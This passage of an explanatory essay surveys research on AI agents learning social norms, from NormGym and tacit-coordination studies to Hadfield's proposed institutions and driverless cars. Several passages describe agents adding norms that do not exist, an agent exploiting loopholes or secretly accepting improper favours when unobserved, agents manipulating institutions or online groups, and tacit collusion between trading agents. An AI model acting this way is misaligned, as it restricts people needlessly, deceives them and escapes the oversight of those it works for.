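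These results may not apply to larger models, since all 12 models tested could run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models can also behave quite differently from one another. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another, and the strategies of the more successful half carried over to the next generation. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude copies did so sparingly and ended up slightly better off, whereas copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources.

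### Two partners, two "natural" choices

Copies of one model can give matching answers simply because they respond alike. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different models match one another, using questions from human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In those experiments, as in the study by Mehta and colleagues, some people simply picked an answer while others tried to match an unseen partner.

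When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This shows that they had similar tendencies, not that they anticipated each other. When asked to match answers, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the answer that stood out to people often depended on culture. The models tended to choose the central option.

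More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list that Aharon and colleagues had shuffled. But when the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. The models seem to have had information about what would stand out to people, but not to have used it until they were prompted to.

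Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied partners who have no history together. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect their payoff. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces their payoff by 5 but guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small payoff.

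Suppose that Bob will read the light as Alice intends with probability *p*. Her average payoff from signalling is then 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 3/4. Without a precedent, Alice has no reason to think *p* is above 1/2, where the average payoff is 0, so she should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 played Bob and took the light to mean a dog. Each model justified its reading as the usual or natural one, although Gemini also wrote in its reasoning that nothing inherently favoured either code. In Sugden's terms, each model had found an analogy that stood out to it but had no evidence that its partner would notice the same one.

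Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy did not solve the problem. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Stronger models are not reliably better at this. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly chose the safe option in the original game. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

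Hayler and colleagues helped the agents by giving them a short written principle, which was to avoid any choice that relied on an arbitrary convention. The agents then removed the wall consistently. But in games where they could have built up a convention by playing together, the same principle made them too cautious to start one.

### Learning a hidden rule in a café

Unlike Alice and Bob, newcomers to an established group have a norm to learn, and the group's behaviour should help them find it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this in a simulated café, a grid of squares with a counter, chairs and three doors. Between six and ten agents move around it one square at a time. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door, and earns 10 points for each. It also has to follow a norm that nobody has told it about.

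Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms, of four kinds:

- **Access (12 norms).** For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure (11 norms).** For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination (16 norms).** These set the shape of the queue, which might go one step to the left and then straight back from the counter.
- **Allocation (11 norms).** For example, agents in orange shirts sit at the top left, those in green at the bottom left and those in blue at the bottom right.

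These are silly rules in the technical sense introduced earlier, so a model is unlikely to have met them in its training text.

Agents can break the norm, but when one does, a red cross appears on it for one step, visible to everyone. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each of its own violations, as much as it earns from both errands combined. At least one other agent ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer violations to learn from. For 200 steps, the newcomer does its errands while writing down and revising its best guess at the norm.

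Li and colleagues then test the newcomer with its final guess fixed, three times in the café and three times in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both errands without breaking the norm. The table shows the percentage of successful tests in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
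|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm** | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| **Best human per norm** | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four small open models succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not following it. What the models learned mostly carried over to new settings, where Opus 5, for instance, still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

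Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. Li and colleagues reported the best human result rather than the average because they wanted to check that people could solve the task. An average person might do better or worse than Opus 5. Li and colleagues did not test stronger models released by December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

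### Learning from other people's behaviour

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking norms and being penalised. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and barely at all after seeing agents comply. Most human participants said they had relied either mainly on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

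In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red cross. Since every violation in NormGym brings a red cross, any one of these moves showed that the guess was wrong. The model dropped the guess only after being penalised itself.

This is a serious weakness for a newcomer, because when a norm works well she mostly sees people complying with it. If she learns only from her own mistakes, she has to offend the group to find out what it expects, and until then she cannot use its norms to predict what anyone will do.

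The models also inferred norms that did not exist. In Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were additions with no basis in the café, such as areas to keep out of. In one run, it described the queue correctly but added a required route to the exit. Such rules do not necessarily cause a violation, but they can make the newcomer avoid harmless behaviour and expect others to avoid it too.

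Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It never succeeded before training, and its best success rate afterwards was 13.7%, after it had practised both choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' actions were allowed. Even then, it hardly learned from watching others. A larger model might benefit more.

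### Joining a closed conversation

Real groups often just stop talking to someone who breaks a norm, which is a less explicit signal than a red cross that shows everyone who just broke it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sanction. A newcomer and two established agents answered difficult exam questions, and could then improve their answers by reading one another's reasoning. The established agents shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response", without explaining why.

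The 48 norms included adding a check mark, writing fewer than 30 words and replacing "therefore" with the made-up word "plok". The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. It answered many more questions correctly when it could read the others' reasoning, which gave it an incentive to learn the norm.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer a memory of the ten most recent debates, including messages that followed the norm. The newcomer still seldom followed it, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, hardly helped. The memory contained the evidence, but nothing prompted the models to look for a norm in it, whereas in NormGym they had to write down a guess at every step.

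The researchers then tried several designs in which a second model edited the newcomer's draft to fit the group's norms. In the simplest, the second model only made the draft resemble the established agents' messages, and the edited drafts complied about 61% of the time. In another, it first stated the norm and then applied it, which worked well with one model and very badly with two others. Across all designs, compliance averaged 61% for norms that needed only a small insertion, such as a symbol, but 17% for those that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice. Some of these failures may come from difficulty with counting rather than failure to learn the norm.

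Wynn and colleagues also gave individual established agents harmless habits that the group did not enforce. Newcomers copied these habits, and the newcomers that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the editing model also treated a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required.

Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, and children do something similar when they overimitate. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside, but the models mostly did not. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best editing model, the newcomer's accuracy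 and compliance both fell by more than half, because the copied habits used up the space it needed for the norm and the answer.

A stronger model did better in NormGym. When Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time with six of eight norms that it had previously learned perfectly. Its greater ability may explain the difference, but the red crosses may also have helped, because they distinguish a norm from a habit much more clearly than silence does. Testing the same models with both kinds of sanction would help separate these explanations. Wynn and colleagues did not use the strongest models as editors, and those might copy more selectively.

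### What the made-up norms leave out

Made-up norms keep a model from relying on what it has read, but they also remove help that newcomers normally have. A real café with an unusual queue still resembles other cafés, and someone who is unsure can ask the barista. In other ways the tests are easier than real life. The norm never changes, all violations count equally, and the established agents never disagree about what breaks it. The newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, so the test does not measure whether it would enforce the norm on others, which is part of following a norm in a community.

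Experimenters also tell the agents what they stand to gain or lose. Anagnou and Salge point out that agents doing real work often have no such explicit payoffs. An agent that buys supplies for a company may be told to get a good deal but also tend to be helpful to the seller's agent. The norms such agents would develop depend partly on tendencies they acquired in training. There is some evidence that one of these tendencies is to conform. In one experiment without payoffs, models often gave up a correct answer when several simulated participants all gave the same wrong one. In another, five of six models conformed more under social pressure, such as when the others would know how they had voted.

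Neither NormGym nor *Reading the Room* measures whether learning a norm helps a newcomer predict the other agents. NormGym could be adapted to test this by having the newcomer predict, before each step, where nearby agents will move, in cafés with and without a norm. If norms make strangers easier to predict, the newcomer's predictions should improve faster in the cafés with a norm, including for agents it has just met.

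## Designing machines that follow norms

If norms are useful because they let people predict one another, a machine working among people has to learn the local norms and also behave predictably. A robot that had learned every norm in a café could still cause collisions if nobody could tell where it was about to go. The two aims are usually compatible, but they sometimes conflict on the road.

### What a robot would need to know

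In 2019, Malle and colleagues listed requirements for robots that follow norms. A robot has to recognise what situation it is in, because few norms apply to more than one. For each norm, it should estimate how many people follow it (prevalence) and how strongly they insist on it (demand). Demand runs from 0 for forbidden actions to 1 for required ones, with optional actions at 0.5. The robot needs both estimates because people may keep insisting on a norm after many of them have stopped following it.

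A robot can also use demand to choose between conflicting norms. Suppose a hospital robot should keep quiet at night, with a demand of 0.8, and warn people about wet floors, with a demand of 0.95 (both numbers are made up). If a nurse is about to slip at night, the robot should speak, because people would object less to the noise than to the lack of a warning. In Malle and colleagues' method, a robot obeys as many norms as it can and breaks those with the lowest demand, for as short a time as possible.

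They identified four sources of evidence about norms, each with gaps:

- **Instructions** are the most direct evidence, but people seldom state their norms.
- **Behaviour** can mislead, because a preference that many people share, such as milk in coffee, can look like a norm.
- **Consequences** help to tell the two apart. Everyone in a queue would rather be served at once, so their waiting suggests that others expect it.
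- **Approval and disapproval** are revealing but often rare. Hardly anyone praises a person for queueing, and where nearly everyone complies there is little to criticise.

Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching, because someone who obeys a rule against shouting isn't visibly doing anything. Malle and colleagues also did not want robots to learn by trial and error among people. They recommended giving a robot a starting set of norms for its job, then letting it learn more and ask for advice.

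Some of the obstacles they described have since eased. In 2019 they thought machines could not yet recognise who was doing what, in which role and where. Learning systems then could imitate behaviour but mostly could not put a norm into words. Current models can describe a photograph of a board meeting and explain what people there expect of one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. Researchers once expected such common-sense limits to be difficult to specify. A language model can already identify a phone as something that probably belongs to somebody, so a designer can simply tell it to act like a human janitor.

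Machines still have difficulty distinguishing norms from habits. In tests by Wynn and colleagues, models copied both.

### Three ways to save a vase

In a 2025 talk, Hadfield discussed a well-known example of a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. One day a vase is in its path. The robot's training did not cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it.

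Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2019 that machines should learn what not to do. He expected ordinary research to teach them tasks such as carrying boxes, and thought catastrophe would come if they didn't know what to avoid. A robot might infer from an unbroken vase in a busy room that people take care not to break it, and from a clean carpet that they don't walk on it in muddy shoes. People struggle to define human values but learn their society's norms quite well, so Shah thought norms could be easier for machines to learn. His aim was also more modest, since norm-following machines would be tools that speed up progress while humans stay in charge. People could work out later what they wanted from more independent machines.

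In Hadfield's account, the worker spares the vase because he imagines what would happen if he broke it. His employer might withhold his pay, and people might think him an idiot and stop recommending him. His contract mentions only boxes, but he fills in the rest by predicting how other people and institutions would judge him. Hadfield wants machines to have this ability too. She thinks developers should not permanently fix a model's values using preferences extracted from people or principles taken from a document, because what people accept keeps changing, as it did with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. She considers a machine aligned if it fits into the system a community uses to decide what is acceptable.

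Leibo and colleagues argue that appropriate behaviour depends on the role and the community, so they would presumably want the robot to act as a careful furniture remover would. A writing assistant for a fantasy game, for example, can describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. They also argue that people who disagree can live together because they have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate, and not because they share some deep objective. Giving every machine the same values could therefore mean that one group imposes its values on the rest.

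All three approaches protect the vase, but they differ in harder cases. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer not to buy from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. On Shah's approach, the agent should refuse if it has learned that such favours are forbidden, but it may have had little chance to learn this, since refusals leave even less evidence than an unbroken vase. On Leibo and colleagues' approach, the agent could do what a purchasing manager would do, although in some towns the manager might give in. Hadfield and her co-authors want the agent to be able to ask whether it should comply.

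### Institutions that answer machines

A human buyer who was unsure about the official's message could ask a lawyer or a colleague for advice. Hadfield and her co-authors propose digital institutions that could give such advice to agents handling thousands of decisions. Some would build on existing services. For example, certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour.

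They also propose a new kind of body, the model specification institution. A retailers' association might set one up and adopt the principle that members' agents ignore political pressure when choosing suppliers. In a doubtful case, such as a supplier accused of unfair labour practices, an agent would send in the details and receive either a human jury's verdict or a prediction of it from a system that people regularly check against real juries. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on these bodies.

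Such an institution could state what counts as wrong and leave enforcement to others, as the Icelandic lawspeaker did. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want AI agents to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to trade with firms that break the law. Dishonest sellers would have less to fear if agents that never boycott anyone replaced human buyers who do.

*Altared Environments* describes a simulation of how a public source of rules can help. Sixteen agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Berries ripened faster the more of them were the same colour, so the group did best by growing only one. But half the agents preferred red and half green, and planting earned nothing, which tempted agents to eat what others had planted. Agents could also punish one another, which cost the target 10 points. The experiment had three conditions:

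- **No rule.** Punishing neither earned nor cost the punisher anything.
- **Hidden rule.** An agent gained 10 points for punishing one that had not planted red, and lost 10 for punishing one that had.
- **Altar.** The same rule applied, but a patch of ground in the middle showed a red berry to any agent that stepped on it.

Without a rule, the agents never settled on a colour. With either version of the rule, over 95% of the berries were eventually red. The agents with an altar earned more reward throughout training and had fewer free-riders. They also punished correctly more and more often, while those with only the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. However, the simulation rewarded agents for enforcing the rule, and the altar always showed the right colour. This suggests that agents learn faster from a visible standard when they are already rewarded for enforcing it, but not that they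 would respect the standard without that reward.

Agents also have to work out which institution the group follows. In *Normative Modules* (2024), language-model agents did this faster with a component added for the purpose. The paper warns that agents might learn to pick whichever institution suits them, or to manipulate it.

### Convention as a safeguard

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives a different reason for following norms. Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but to have a very strong default in its actions towards conventional, expected behaviour and norms that most people share, such as keeping commitments and not lying. This is mainly because an argument can seem sound at every step and still lead to something harmful, so Claude should suspect an argument whose conclusion conflicts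 with widely shared norms. Claude may also lack context or be deceived, and it can repeat the same mistake in many conversations.

Here, convention mainly protects against errors of reasoning, whereas in the coordination models it helps people anticipate one another. The two purposes are related because Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence available to them. People can't easily check a model's private reasoning, but they can see whether the model does what they expected.

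The constitution also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, which resembles the role-based approach of Leibo and colleagues. Hadfield argued in 2025 that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to settle what its general terms mean. Anthropic largely leaves interpretation to Claude, guided by the text and Anthropic's explanations, so Claude has no independent jury to consult about a doubtful case.

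### Driverless cars among human drivers

The law requires drivers to stop completely at a four-way stop, but many only slow down, then settle who goes first by watching one another and creeping forward to show that they intend to go. In 2009, one of Google's test cars obeyed the law but could not take part in this convention. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the car had been unable to get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept inching forward.

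The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* gives another example of the gap between rules and practice. Someone who sees many drivers run a red light on empty streets at night may conclude that people accept this. A car that waits there surprises other drivers, even though the law requires it to.

A made-up example shows when obeying the law makes a car harder to predict. Suppose the law tells drivers to stop at a yellow light if they safely can, but nine out of ten human drivers at a certain distance from the light carry on. Driverless cars always stop. Ann is following another car as the light turns yellow and has to guess whether it will stop. The table shows how often her best guess is wrong.

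| Share of cars that are driverless | Ann cannot tell which they are | Ann can tell |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 10% |
| **10%** | 19% | 9% |
| **40%** | 46% | 6% |
| **70%** | 27% | 3% |
| **100%** | 0% | 0% |

When 40% of cars are driverless, the car ahead stops 46% of the time, because all of the driverless cars stop and so do a tenth of the others. If Ann can't tell them apart, her best guess about whether the car will stop is right just 54% of the time. If she can, she can predict the driverless cars more reliably than the human drivers. So a law-abiding car is unpredictable because other people expect it to behave differently. Designers can make it drive as people do, or make it recognisable and consistent.

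Copying human drivers can bring a company into conflict with the law. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because a feature let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has made its cars more assertive, and a manager told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that this was necessary to operate at scale in San Francisco. That September, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers send a notice to the company instead.

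Some traffic rules are also much less flexible than others. Many people tolerate a rolling stop at an empty junction, but few would excuse a driver who endangered schoolchildren. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Designers can therefore benefit from knowing both how common a behaviour is and how strongly people demand it.

Predictability is only one part of safety. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. Any harm the cars cause by surprising people is evidently smaller than the benefit of a driver that is never drunk or distracted. The comparison does not show whether the cars would be even safer if they drove more like the people around them.

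Making machines recognisable may also matter outside traffic. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that AI agents disclose whom they act for and for what purpose, and that online platforms disclose how they treat agents. A seller who knows that a buyer is an AI agent instructed to get the lowest price can predict its behaviour better than one who thinks it is a person.

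### Bad norms and old ones

In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) object that researchers too readily assume that following norms is good. Suppose a company in western Europe programs a robot receptionist to ask visitors to uncover their faces, as its staff expect. The robot would impose the staff's custom on Muslim women who cover their faces for religious reasons. If experts choose a robot's norms, they may impose their own idea of what is good for people, for example by having it ignore anyone who swears. If users vote on the norms, 51% can overrule 49%. Even people who sincerely support equality may, out of habit, give a male voice to a robot that issues orders.

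A robot can also learn a norm that most people privately reject, like the one that kept wives in Riyadh at home. By following it, the robot would give people more false evidence of what their neighbours think. Coggins and Steinert recommend asking people whether they really endorse a norm or follow it because they think others expect them to. A machine that asked people this in private could also help correct their false beliefs about each other by telling them how many others felt the same.

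Norms can also change faster than a machine updates. In early 2020, Europeans largely stopped shaking hands within weeks. The first people to abandon a norm look just like people breaking it, so a machine can react too late or too soon. Suppose one person in ten breaks a norm that is still in force, and a machine checks the last ten people it saw. If it drops the norm after three violations, it will do so wrongly in about 7% of checks while the norm is in force, but it will notice 95% of the time when half the group has given the norm up. If it waits for six violations, it will almost never drop the norm too soon, but it will notice the change only 38% of the time. Watching whether anyone objects to violations would help, though people sometimes keep objecting after a norm has started to decline.

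Unjust norms are a harder problem, particularly for Hadfield's approach. Courts and legislatures upheld racial segregation in the American South, so a machine aligned with those institutions would have helped to enforce it. Hadfield and her co-authors want institutions that treat people as equals and that the governed can change. These requirements rule out segregation in principle, but a majority can still control a formally democratic institution.

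One partial remedy is to let machines comply with a doubtful norm without punishing people who break it, since harmful norms often last because people enforce them. A delivery robot could follow a village's dress code without reporting anyone who ignored it. But this conflicts with the proposal that agents help to enforce norms. Designers would have to decide which norms deserve enforcement, a moral judgement they cannot settle by observing a community.

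Coggins and Steinert do not want researchers to give up on norm-following robots. They recommend updating robots' norms regularly and involving people from marginalised groups in the design.

### Loopholes and missing rules

A machine pursuing a forbidden result may look for the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. Suppose the retailer tells its purchasing agent never to accept money from suppliers. A supplier who has been delivering late offers to report the retailer's competitor to regulators on false grounds, in return for a new contract. No money changes hands, so a literal reading of the instruction allows the deal. Shah thought such evasions were very likely if a machine's norms never changed, but that there might be no problem if the norms changed along with the world.

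Adding a rule against false reports would close that loophole but leave others. In Hadfield's view, no set of rules can be complete, so the agent has to predict how the community would judge the offer. But predicting judgements isn't enough, because an agent that only wants to avoid punishment will accept the offer if it expects no one to find out.

Hadfield and her co-authors therefore separate competence from compliance. A competent agent does nearly as well as one that knew all the norms from the start. They measure non-compliance by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits, noticed or not, than it would if it followed the community's norms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deals and secretly accepts five improper favours, where a compliant agent would have accepted none. It may be highly competent, since it earned well and nobody punished it, but its non-compliance score is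 five. However, nobody can calculate that score without discovering the favours. Wynn and colleagues also warn that agents skilled at picking up conventions could use them to deceive or manipulate online groups.

In a situation that no norm clearly covers, a machine can stop and ask, as Malle and colleagues recommended. This works less well when many machines ask at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each junction as a four-way stop. But some asked the company's staff for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived together that cars stood waiting and blocked traffic. Asking was a sensible precaution for a single car, but a fleet also needs a fallback that other drivers can anticipate, such as pulling over.

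### When machines change the norms

A machine may join a community whose norms already exist, but once machines are numerous, people adapt to them too. Coggins and Steinert cite reports that people who regularly use voice assistants can start speaking to other people in commands. They add that even a robot nurse with perfect manners would create new norms, because patients would have to learn what not to ask it for, and human nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the broader concern that agents that take over roles from people, such as driving, could strain and eventually break the norms and institutions that people maintain.

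In the naming game, a committed minority of about a quarter was enough to overturn a convention. A fleet of cars running the same software resembles such a minority, because the cars all behave alike and don't give way to social pressure. The threshold on real roads could be quite different, though, because drivers care about more than matching one another. Agents can also affect each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in which interactions among many agents produce unplanned patterns, including tacit collusion between agents that trade electricity. Testing each agent separately could miss such patterns.

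At Hadfield's talk, an audience member worried that institutions could drift away from what people want as machines do more of the work of running them. Hadfield replied that machines can be aligned with human institutions without taking part in them, and that people can decide whether agents may ever vote or sit on juries. This is a good answer for courts and elections, but it is less reassuring for informal norms, which change through what people and machines do every day. A company can change how thousands of cars behave at a yellow light with one software update, so other drivers would need advance notice, as Swedish drivers had in 1967, to know what to expect.
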